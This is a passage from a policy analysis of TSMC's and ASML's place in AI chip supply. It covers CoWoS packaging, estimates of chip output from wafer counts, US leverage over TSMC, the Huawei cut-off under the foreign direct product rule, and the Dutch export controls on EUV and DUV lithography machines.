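Intel also missed the growth in phones. Before the first iPhone came out, its chief executive, Paul Otellini, turned down the chance to make the processor because the price Apple offered looked too low. He had greatly underestimated how many iPhones Apple would sell. TSMC later got that business and the experience that came with it. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over AMD's fabs, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. Outside China, that left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel trying to make the most advanced processors.

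### Why AI chips need TSMC twice

TSMC makes the processor die, and a memory company makes the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The interposer has room for thousands of short connections, so the processor can get data from memory fast enough to keep working.

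CoWoS also gets around a limit on die size. A standard lithography machine exposes an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², so a single die can't be any larger. An H100 die, at 814 mm², is close to the limit. Designers who want a bigger processor have to join several dies in one package. TSMC has made packages 3.5 times the exposure area since 2024, according to its annual report. On an earnings call in October 2026, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that packages about five times the exposure area were in volume production and that his engineers were working on versions nine and fourteen times that area, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

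Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's CoWoS packaging. A shortage of packaging capacity limited AI chip production in 2023. TSMC has since added much more capacity, but analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 AI chip output from four million to three million, reportedly because of limited packaging capacity. Packaging is also a growing business for TSMC, at nearly 10 percent of revenue, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

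TSMC can't make up for a shortage of HBM. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many memory wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary working memory, and two of its three makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The cooperation argument usually centers on TSMC and ASML, but these memory makers could also hold up the supply of AI chips.

### From wafers to chips

Someone who knows how many wafers a fab has processed can estimate how many AI chips came out of it. Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers of an 814 mm² processor. Each wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of 70,686 mm². Dividing by the area of a die gives 86.8, but dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so some of them would hang over the edge. A standard formula corrects for this:

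dies per wafer ≈ wafer area / die area − π × wafer diameter / √(2 × die area)

86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

The two yields from the earlier table then give:

| | 44% yield | 67% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Working dies per wafer | 28 | 42 |
| Working dies from 10,000 wafers | 280,000 | 420,000 |
| Finished chips, if each needs two dies | 140,000 | 210,000 |

The wafer count alone gives a wide range of estimates because the observer doesn't know the yield, but packaging records can narrow the range. Suppose each chip uses one die and the packaging plant has turned out 300,000 chips. The fab must have produced at least 300,000 working dies from its 630,000 attempts, so the yield was at least about 48 percent and the lower estimate is too low. Memory supply can set an upper limit. If each chip needs five HBM stacks, as the H100 does, 1.5 million stacks are enough for at most 300,000 chips.

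These counts are harder to use if the fab has a reason to cheat. At the higher yield, it would have 120,000 working dies beyond the 300,000 in packages. The fab might be holding them until memory arrives, or it might have sent them elsewhere and reported them as scrap. An inspector would need the fab's test records to tell which.

TSMC's public figures aren't detailed enough to show which wafers are used for AI chips. The company shipped 15 million wafers in 2025 (converting smaller wafers to their 300 mm equivalent), but it doesn't say how many went to each node or customer. Three million AI chips with two H100-sized dies each would take only about 143,000 wafers at the higher yield, or about 1 percent of that year's shipments.

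### TSMC's market position

By the usual measure, TSMC had 69.9 percent of the world foundry market in 2025, up from 64.4 percent in 2024, and Samsung was second with 7.2 percent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. TSMC puts its share at 40 percent of a broader market it calls "Foundry 2.0", which includes packaging, testing and companies such as Intel that make their own chips. Both measures include many simple chips for cars and appliances, so TSMC's 90 percent share of the most advanced chips is more relevant to AI.

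The newest nodes account for a growing share of TSMC's business. The annual figures below are from TSMC's management report, and those for the third quarter of 2026 are from Huang (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

| Share of wafer revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | – | 8% |
| 3 nm | 18% | 24% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 34% | 36% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 17% | 14% | 10% |
| All nodes of 7 nm and below | 69% | 74% | 79% |

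The 2 nm share had been 3 percent in the second quarter, according to TSMC (2026). Total revenue was $122.4 billion in 2025 and $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

TSMC reports that 58 percent of its 2025 revenue came from "high-performance computing", but that category also includes PCs and game consoles. AI processors alone accounted for a percentage in the high teens, according to MarketBeat, and TSMC's managers expected that revenue to grow by more than 50 percent a year through 2029. At that rate, AI processors would earn TSMC about as much in 2029 as its whole business did in 2025. A limit on AI computing would therefore mean giving up TSMC's main source of growth, which undercuts Aguirre's expectation that most hardware companies would find such a limit easy to bear.

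### A shortage of chips

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies most often ran short of electricity for their data centres. CNAS found that by 2026 chip production had become the tightest limit. TSMC's 3 nm lines went from about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 to 100 percent or more by the end of the year, partly because the company put off maintenance. Customers had booked all its 2 nm capacity through 2028. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps design Google's chips.

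The shortage came partly from chipmakers' caution. They had expanded after the shortages of the pandemic, then found that customers had placed duplicate orders to be sure of getting enough. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand took off, and a new fab takes two to four years to build. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. As a hedge, TSMC was holding capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

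Much of this evidence comes from executives whose companies benefit from appearing sold out. Rental prices are more independent evidence, and they also suggest strong demand. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive. TSMC's spending suggests that it expects demand to last. By October 2026, it had nearly 25 construction projects under way and planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion that year. It had added another 3 nm fab in Taiwan, due to start production in 2028.

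CNAS concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to restrict exports, since every AI chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. Its best example is from March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China and Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to Vera Rubin chips for American buyers. Both chips need HBM and CoWoS packaging, though the exchange isn't quite one for one because the H200 uses an older node.

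The same shortage gives TSMC leverage over American companies. When TSMC can't fill every order, it decides which companies get chips, and a company whose request it has already refused is in a poor position to threaten it.

### How close Samsung and Intel are

Both rivals have sometimes beaten TSMC to a new technology. Samsung began 3 nm production in 2022, a few months before TSMC, using a new type of transistor that TSMC adopted only at 2 nm. But Samsung's yields were poor, and it attracted few large customers. In 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, which suggests that at least one big buyer wanted an alternative to TSMC. Samsung's foundry sales that year were still about a tenth of TSMC's.

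Intel's 18A process, which went into production in 2025, delivers power through the back of the chip, leaving more room for wiring on the front. TSMC planned to introduce its own form of backside power delivery in the second half of 2026. Intel is also ahead with High-NA EUV machines. Wei says TSMC is waiting until 2030 because the technology will be mature and cheap enough by then, and he denies that adopting it later than competitors puts TSMC at a disadvantage.

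The bigger gap is in orders. Intel has to persuade outside designers to trust a company that also sells processors, the problem Chang set out to avoid. Intel also buys chips from TSMC, reportedly including 2 nm chips, according to techsoda, a newsletter on Taiwan's technology industry. When TSMC turned away orders in 2026, neither rival had enough proven capacity to take over production of the leading AI chips. Switching would have been slow in any case, because engineers design a chip around one foundry's process and would have had to redo much of the work.

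Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, might add capacity without adding a competitor. In October 2026, Wei said that TSMC was discussing how it could use the plant, and that TSMC would have to operate it.

### TSMC's ties to the United States

TSMC's strongest tie to the United States is its customers. Companies headquartered in North America provided 75 percent of its revenue in 2025, or about $92 billion, while Chinese companies provided 9 percent, or about $11 billion. TSMC's largest customer accounted for 19 percent and its second largest for 17 percent. TSMC does not name them in its annual report, but the largest is reportedly Nvidia, which overtook Apple, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026).

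TSMC relies less on sales to China than ASML does, so choosing between the United States and China would be easier for TSMC if sales were the only concern. But TSMC also owns fabs in Nanjing and Shanghai, and the Chinese government could retaliate against them. These fabs make older chips and earned NT$39 billion in 2025, about 2 percent of TSMC's profit.

Chip-design software, nearly all of it American, ties TSMC to the United States less directly. TSMC certifies programs from 13 software companies for its advanced processes, and its customers use them to prepare designs that its fabs can manufacture. If Washington cut off the software, those customers would be hurt first, and most of the large ones are American. Threatening a cutoff is therefore more useful against a particular chip designer, such as a Chinese company, than against TSMC.

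TSMC depends more directly on American manufacturing equipment. It uses deposition and etching machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, and inspects wafers for defects with machines from KLA, another American company. Losing KLA would lower the yields that keep TSMC ahead. A ban on new equipment would delay the fabs under construction. Existing fabs could run for a while, but their machines need spare parts and regular service, and TSMC has already been putting off maintenance to increase output.

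The United States would find it harder to use raw materials as a threat. TSMC's report lists five suppliers for each main group of materials, including wafers, chemicals and gases, and the company buys from several at once to reduce the risk of a shortage. The report identifies the suppliers only by letter, so it doesn't show how many are American.

American shareholders don't control TSMC. Depositary receipts, which let investors trade TSMC's shares in New York, represent 20.5 percent of the company, but they belong to many separate owners. Two Vanguard funds together hold another 2.6 percent. The Taiwanese government's National Development Fund holds 6.4 percent and has a seat on the board, according to TSMC's annual report. Several directors have run American companies, among them Michael Splinter, a former chief executive of Applied Materials. The New York listing makes TSMC subject to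 American securities law, but that law mainly governs what the company tells investors.

### American dependence on TSMC

American companies would also struggle to replace TSMC. Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Google rely on it for advanced chips, and the fabs TSMC is building in Arizona will take years to supply much of what they need. The Stimson Center points out that Taiwan has more than 300 chip companies, many of them close together, covering everything from design to testing. Another country can't reproduce that by building a single fab. Taiwanese often speak of a "silicon shield", the hope that the United States will protect the island because Americans need its chips.

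A break in supply would affect TSMC and American companies at different speeds. If American toolmakers stopped supplying TSMC, it would lose its new fabs first and then, over months, some of its existing output. If TSMC stopped shipping, American companies would run short of new AI chips as soon as their stocks ran out, and could not place most of their orders elsewhere. A complete cutoff is therefore a weak threat for Washington.

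Washington can more believably threaten smaller penalties, such as a fine, a tariff or a ban on serving one Chinese customer, because these could cost TSMC money without interrupting American orders. The third premise of the cooperation argument, that defiance costs more than compliance, is therefore most convincing when Washington asks for something limited. TSMC can give up an $11 billion Chinese business to protect a $92 billion North American one. A worldwide cap on AI chips would reduce the North American business itself, and many of TSMC's largest customers would have the same reason to resist it.

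## EUV exports and the Huawei cut-off, 2018–2021

In 2019, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2020, TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment that was probably its second-largest customer. The U.S. government wanted both results. It could restrict TSMC's chips with a binding rule, but it had to persuade the Netherlands to stop the machine.

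### A Chinese order for an EUV machine

SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. ASML has never publicly named the customer. ASML needed a Dutch export licence because lithography machines fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. No member can veto another's exports, so the decision belonged to the Dutch government, which granted the licence.

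Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, describes the American response, relying mostly on unnamed sources. U.S. officials looked for a legal way to block the sale themselves and discussed it with the Dutch government in at least four rounds of talks. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale.

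ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July, Rutte visited the White House, where American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology. Shortly afterwards, the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence. ASML did not ship the $150 million machine, and in January 2020 the company was still waiting for an answer to a new application.

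Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked. The timing is consistent with this, but the Dutch government never explained its decision. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences. Dutch ministers may have come to share the American view of the risk, or may have worried about relations with Washington. The sources describe appeals to shared security but no explicit threat.

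It is clearer that ASML did not give up the sale voluntarily. It applied for a new licence after the old one expired, and complied with Dutch law when it did not receive one. The immediate loss was small, since one machine was worth about 1 percent of its 2019 sales. ASML still expected its sales in China to grow in 2020 because it could ship older types of machine there, though the Netherlands began restricting some of these in 2023. The loss of future EUV orders was more serious, because a foundry that adopts EUV needs many machines and years of servicing.

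The decision was also easy for the Dutch government to carry out, because Dutch law already required a licence. Ministers could let the licence lapse without passing a new law or announcing a ban.

### The de minimis rule

The Commerce Department had checked whether American law already covered the machine. U.S. export controls apply to anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces. American goods are subject to the EAR wherever they are. A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if it contains enough controlled American content or is the direct product of certain American technology or software (BIS, Federal Register, 2020).

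The de minimis rule sets how much American content brings a foreign-made product under U.S. export controls. In 2019, the threshold was 25 percent of the product's value for most products going to China and 10 percent for those going to embargoed countries such as Iran.

Suppose a $150 million machine contains $30 million of controlled American content:

$30 million / $150 million = 20 percent

The manufacturer can ship the machine without an American licence under a 25 percent threshold, which allows up to $37.5 million of controlled American content. It needs a licence under a 10 percent threshold, which lowers the limit to $15 million.

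Only "controlled" content counts towards the total, meaning parts that would need an American licence if shipped separately to the same buyer. An ordinary American cable that needs no such licence does not count, whatever its price.

Commerce audited ASML's EUV machine and found that controlled American parts made up less than 25 percent of it, according to one of Reuters's sources. That figure excludes uncontrolled American parts, so it doesn't show how much of the machine was American. Because of the result, the U.S. government could not directly block the sale and needed Dutch consent to stop it.

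By late 2019, Commerce was considering a lower threshold for some cases. That would have covered the machine in the example, but the manufacturer could have brought it back within the limit by replacing $15 million of the American parts with non-American ones, reducing the American share to 10 percent. ASML would have found it hard to replace Cymer's light source, but easier to replace parts that European or Japanese companies also make.

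BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. According to Steinfeld's 2025 law journal article, *Chips, China and Choke Points*, BIS would presume against licensing items needed only to make chips at 10 nm or below. But the listing applied only to goods already subject to American regulations, which did not cover a Dutch machine under the 25 percent threshold. SMIC still lacked an EUV machine because the Dutch government had not licensed one.

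In December 2024, BIS went much further and extended its jurisdiction to a wide range of chipmaking tools with any American content. The rule was broad enough to cover ASML's machines, but it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, and so left the Dutch to license ASML's exports.

### How U.S. rules reached chips made in Taiwan

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. American companies then needed licences to supply Huawei, and Google cut off Huawei's access to Android updates. TSMC kept shipping to Huawei, and its chairman, Mark Liu, said in June that it would continue to do so, according to the Taipei Times (2019).

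This was legal because the listing covered only goods subject to American regulations, and the chips TSMC made for Huawei in Taiwan were not. The de minimis rule did not apply to them because it is based on a product's American content, not the machines used to make it, and a fab full of American tools can produce a chip with no American parts.

The foreign direct product rule takes account of how a product was made. In 2019, whether it applied also depended on how BIS classified the American technology and the finished product, and on where the product was going. The rule mainly covered goods that BIS controlled for national security reasons, and it did not cover Huawei's phone processors.

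On 15 May 2020, BIS introduced a version aimed at Huawei. Under the text in the Federal Register, a foundry outside the United States needed a licence to supply a chip if all of these were true:

1. The plant, or equipment essential to making the chip, was the direct product of specified American technology or software.
2. The chip was the direct product of technology or software from Huawei or a listed affiliate, such as a chip design.
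3. The foundry knew that the chip was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

TSMC met all three conditions because it used American deposition, etching and inspection tools, made processors designed by Huawei's chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, and knew who was buying them. Tools made abroad from the specified American technology also counted. Another part of the rule covered chip designs that Huawei had created with the specified American software.

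Huawei could still buy chips designed by another company, even if TSMC made them with the same tools. On 17 August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed this gap by removing the condition about Huawei's designs. The rule now applied to a chip "no matter from whose design" if the foundry knew that it would go into a Huawei product or that Huawei was a party to the sale.

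The table shows whether TSMC needed an American licence for an ordinary chip made in Taiwan under each set of rules:

| Chip and buyer | Entity List, May 2019 | Rule of May 2020 | Rule of August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's design, sold to Huawei | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another company's design, sold to Huawei | No | No | Yes |
| Another company's design, with no link to Huawei | No | No | No |

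The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also interpreted the rule broadly. When a commenter asked which equipment was "essential", BIS said the term covered any equipment in the specified categories used at any stage of production, including testing. It refused an industry association's request to exempt some older types of chip, made at nodes such as 28 nm and 130 nm. BIS would presume against granting licences, except for products for 4G and older networks, which it would consider case by case.

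BIS didn't need Taiwan's consent or a vote in Congress for any of this. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the foreign direct product rule by 2025, most of them written after 2018, and notes that BIS also hears appeals against its own licence refusals.

BIS can enforce its rules abroad by fining foreign companies that break them or cutting them off from American goods, and TSMC depended on American tools. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) in July, an analyst asked whether the company might build an advanced production line without any American content over the next five or ten years. Management replied that advancing the technology that way would be extremely difficult and that the company wasn't trying to.

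### TSMC stops supplying Huawei

TSMC didn't want the rule. In April 2020, while a draft was circulating, Liu said the company shared the American chip industry's concerns, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q1 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2020). But on 15 May, the day the rule took effect, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and announced that it intended to build a fab in Arizona. News of the halt came out on 18 May in a Nikkei report, which Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020) relayed.

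At the annual shareholders' meeting on 9 June, someone asked Liu about losing HiSilicon's orders. Lincoln Daily News' *TSMC says could fill order gap if unable to sell chips to Huawei* quotes him as answering, "We hope that won't happen." On 16 July, TSMC told investors that it was complying fully and had no plans to ship to Huawei after 14 September. Liu did not say whether TSMC would apply for a licence to continue shipping, Caixin Global (2020) reported. TSMC made its last shipments to Huawei on 14 September.

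TSMC complied promptly, but it did no more than the law required. The rule let foundries deliver chips already in production on 15 May if they shipped them by the September deadline, and TSMC kept shipping until then. It had also greatly expanded its business with Huawei after the Entity List decision. TSMC's annual reports don't name its large customers, but analysts told the Taipei Times (2021) that the second largest was probably Huawei. These are the figures for that customer from the 2019 and 2020 reports of TSMC:

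| Year | Sales to the customer | Share of TSMC's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NT$83.9 billion | 8% |
| 2019 | NT$152.9 billion | 14% |
| 2020 | NT$167.4 billion | 12% |

If the customer was Huawei, TSMC's sales to it rose by 82 percent in 2019, the year the U.S. government blacklisted the company. They rose again in 2020, even though TSMC could ship for only eight and a half months. Monthly sales during that period averaged about 55 percent more than in 2019. Huawei was probably stockpiling chips before the deadline.

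Other customers filled the gap almost at once. TSMC's own forecasts for its 2020 revenue growth, in U.S. dollars, kept rising:

| Date | Forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|
| April | Mid to high teens |
| July | Above 20%, including the effect of the Huawei rule |
| October | About 30% |

TSMC gave the October forecast on its *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), where management said that its fabs had been much busier than expected. Actual growth for the year was 31.4 percent. In the fourth quarter, the first without any sales to Huawei, revenue was $12.68 billion, up 4.4 percent from the third quarter, according to TSMC (2021).

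Losing Huawei left TSMC more dependent on American customers. North America provided 73 percent of its revenue in that fourth quarter, up from 59 percent a year earlier, according to S&P Global. Defying the U.S. government would therefore put more of TSMC's business at risk than before.

Compliance also brought a legal risk in China. In January 2021, the Chinese government adopted a blocking statute, a law meant to counter foreign sanctions. It lets Chinese companies sue a multinational for losses caused by its compliance with a foreign law. TSMC warned in its 2020 annual report that measures like this could lead to significant legal liability, though it said they had not yet materially affected its results.

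### What happened to Huawei

Huawei's revenue grew slightly in 2020, while the company still had chips in stock, and then fell. The German Marshall Fund's *Transatlantic Cooperation on Semiconductors* attributes a 29 percent fall in revenue to sanctions and political pressure. The consumer business, mostly phones, lost about half its revenue in 2021.

Huawei was briefly the world's largest phone seller in mid-2020. That November it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which could then buy chips as a separate company. Huawei's 2021 flagship phones lacked 5G, consistent with BIS's policy that it could license sales of 4G chips but not more advanced ones.

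TSMC's withdrawal explains only part of the decline. The sale of Honor also removed revenue from Huawei's accounts, and Huawei's new phones had lacked Google's apps since 2019, which hurt sales outside China. Still, Huawei had nowhere else to get its most advanced chip designs made. Samsung also relied on American tools, so the same rule applied to its foundry, and SMIC's processes were years behind.

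Fortune (2024) reported that, after TSMC's break with Huawei, the research firm TechInsights found an advanced TSMC-made processor in a Huawei AI chip in 2024, apparently obtained through another TSMC customer. Huawei said it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect.

### Binding rules and diplomacy

The German Marshall Fund credits American diplomacy, more than the foreign direct product rule, with stopping the EUV sale. The difference between diplomacy and a legal rule affects how much readers can learn about ASML and TSMC from the EUV and Huawei cases.

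TSMC chose to obey an American rule. ASML never faced that choice, because the Dutch government withheld the export licence, which made the sale illegal under Dutch law. If the Dutch government had renewed the licence and the U.S. government had still objected, ASML would have had to choose between filling a lawful order and complying with the U.S. objection. The EUV case is therefore good evidence that the Dutch government would cooperate with the United States in 2019, but it offers little evidence of whether ASML would have done so on its own.

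Diplomacy was also slower than regulation. U.S. officials spent more than a year trying to stop one machine, while TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders on the day the rule took effect. BIS widened the rule three months later. U.S. officials would have had to reopen talks with the Netherlands to get a wider ban, and Dutch ministers could have refused.

The Dutch decision was also easier to reverse. A later Dutch government could have licensed the machine without U.S. approval, but TSMC couldn't lawfully resume sales to Huawei unless BIS granted a licence or changed the rule, regardless of the Taiwanese government's position.

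But a binding rule of this kind works only on companies that need American technology, and it gives them a reason to reduce that need, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts. TSMC saw no practical way to do without American tools in 2020. A manufacturer of simpler chips might have found one, and a toolmaker whose machine was only slightly over a de minimis threshold might have replaced enough American parts to get under it. ASML couldn't have escaped a Dutch refusal by changing suppliers, because Dutch consent didn't depend on the American share of its parts.

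### How much TSMC risked

Sceptics can argue that TSMC's compliance proves little because it cost the company little money. Other customers wanted the capacity, and TSMC had a record year. It might have behaved differently if the capacity had gone unused.

TSMC couldn't have known in May 2020 that demand would hold up so well. A month earlier, it had cut its growth forecast because of the pandemic, and even the lower forecast depended on COVID-19 stabilising in June. Management expected revenue to be flat or slightly lower in the second half of the year and warned that the company's fabs might be less busy. It was particularly worried about the new 5 nm lines, since Huawei was one of the few customers ready for such an advanced process. In June, Liu expected "a hole in demand for 5-nanometer capacity", according to the Taipei Times (2020).

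Liu told shareholders that TSMC would replace Huawei's orders "in a very short time", though he found it hard to predict how quickly. Other customers had already approached the company about the capacity Huawei would leave free, and in April TSMC had kept its plan to spend $15 billion to $16 billion on expansion.

Complying would have made sense for TSMC even if nobody had taken over Huawei's orders. It would then have lost about 14 percent of its revenue, or roughly $5 billion a year at the 2019 level. But American customers accounted for 61 percent of its sales in 2020, and after a serious breach TSMC could also have lost access to the tools it needed to serve its other customers. Strong demand in 2020 made the decision painless, but TSMC would probably have made the same one without it.

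## Dutch limits on older lithography machines, 2022–2024

After the Dutch government refused to license EUV machines for China, ASML could still sell its DUV machines there, including the immersion models that can produce 7 nm chips. Between 2022 and 2024, the U.S. government got the Netherlands to restrict most of ASML's immersion machines too. ASML obeyed every rule while selling China as many machines as they allowed.

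### The American controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the equipment rules targeted Chinese production of processors at 16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, and flash storage chips with 128 layers or more.

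The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 11 types of tool that only advanced fabs need, with a presumption that it would deny licences to supply them to any Chinese-owned company. Many other tools suit both old and new processes, and suppliers needed a licence for those only if the fab was making chips beyond the thresholds. SMIC's 14 nm plants therefore lost access to both kinds of tool, while its 28 nm plants could still buy the general-purpose kind. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of certain chips in China.

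The United States imposed export controls before its allies had agreed to do the same. CSIS gives two reasons. First, Chinese companies expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so a long negotiation would have given them time to stockpile. Second, the Biden administration wanted to show allies that it wouldn't ask them to bear costs that American companies were not bearing. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called the rules a "down payment".

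Because the United States acted alone, ASML could still ship immersion machines to China from the Netherlands, and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell many tools there that competed with American ones. American toolmakers complained that foreign rivals were still doing business in one of their biggest markets, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times.

The gap could also have grown. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of the product lines that American companies dominated, because developing a rival tool could cost billions of dollars for a small share of the market. With American companies barred from selling these tools to China, a newcomer could have had that market to itself and later used the profits to compete elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but as little as a year or two with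 Dutch or Japanese help.

### The January 2023 understanding

The Dutch government at first resisted in public. In November 2022, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States couldn't simply impose changes on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too." Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, quotes the remark in *Challenges to Chokepoints* and interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the negotiations.

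President Biden raised the immersion machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded talks with the Netherlands and Japan. Some officials told CSIS that the result was an "understanding" and not yet a formal deal, because the governments still had details to settle.

The governments have never published the terms. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed two of them to CSIS:

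- The Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China.
- They would stop their companies from replacing the equipment that American companies could no longer sell.

CSIS inferred the rest from the American rules and Dutch law. It expected the lithography limits to cover EUV and immersion DUV machines and their components, and thought they might extend to technical advice.

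Fear of Chinese retaliation was probably the main reason for the secrecy. China had used trade restrictions to punish other countries before, and a public signing ceremony would have given it an obvious target. Dutch law also made secrecy easy, because the government could switch from judging licence applications case by case to presuming it would refuse them without having to publish the change.

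### The Dutch licence rule of September 2023

On 8 March 2023, Schreinemacher told parliament about the coming controls. Her letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), gives three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted military uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependence and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. It mentions talks with "international partners" but names neither the United States nor China.

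The letter also explains why the Netherlands needed its own list. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which already covered EUV machines, changes its lists only by consensus, so Russia, a member, could block a proposal. EU law lets a member state control additional goods on grounds of public security, and under Dutch law a minister can do this by order. The cabinet therefore didn't need a vote in parliament, although ASML had thought one was required.

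The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) appeared in the government gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It covers several kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some deposition tools. A DUV lithography machine needs an export licence if it meets two technical tests.

The first test is a resolution of 45 nm or less. The order calculates this with the standard resolution formula, setting k1 at 0.25. For an immersion machine, that gives:

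0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

The Wassenaar list had the same 45 nm limit but set k1 at 0.35, which gives about 50 nm for the same machine. Changing k1 was enough to bring immersion machines under export control. The most advanced dry DUV machines, with an aperture of 0.93, have a resolution of about 52 nm under the Dutch calculation, so they remain outside the controls.

The second test is overlay, or how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. Multiple patterning depends on this accuracy. The order covers machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less.

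ASML concluded that the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion systems, which then included the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, met both tests. Its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) says that it would need export licences for them. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i remained outside Dutch controls. If CSIS was right that the January understanding covered immersion machines in general, the Dutch government had at first controlled only some of the machines it had agreed to control.

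The order required a licence for exports but did not ban them. On the day it took effect, ASML said the government had licensed it to keep shipping the newly controlled machines to China until the end of the year, according to TiPost's *ASML*.

### The licences withdrawn around January 2024

ASML used that permission heavily. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. U.S. officials objected when they learned of the licences. One former official recalled a conversation with the Dutch about a commitment that had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". In November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him.

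On 1 January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. Dutch News' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) puts the price of the machines at €80 million to €90 million each and cites a Bloomberg report that the government had acted under American pressure.

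The withdrawal came when the licence was about to expire, and ASML had already warned Chinese customers not to expect these models from 2024. The company expected no material effect on its 2023 results. But the withdrawal showed that the Dutch government would revoke a licence it had already granted. The 2023 order allows this for reasons of "national foreign and security policy", even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

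### Washington reaches the older models

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had targeted the machines that the Dutch order left out. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), released on 17 October, covered lithography machines with an overlay error above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, the range of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It removed the 25 percent de minimis threshold for such machines when they were bound for advanced chip production, which brought them under American jurisdiction.

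The rule exempted any country that had put the same machines on its own export control list. BIS explained that it would not need to add its own controls in that case.

The exception left the Dutch government with two options. If it did nothing, ASML would need U.S. permission to send a Dutch machine to an advanced Chinese fab. If it added the machine to its own export control list, ASML would apply to the Dutch government instead, which would then regain control of the decision.

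Almost eleven months later, the Staatscourant's *wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) extended the licence requirement to machines with an overlay error between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, the same range as the American rule. The order appeared on 6 September 2024 and took effect the next day. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) called this a "technical change" with no effect on its financial outlook, since the company would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) described it as a practical move that should ease some of the tension between the two governments.

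The table shows whose licence ASML needed to ship each type of machine from the Netherlands to China:

| Machine | September 2023 | November 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:2000i and later | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | None | American, for advanced fabs | Dutch |
| Dry DUV | None | None | None |

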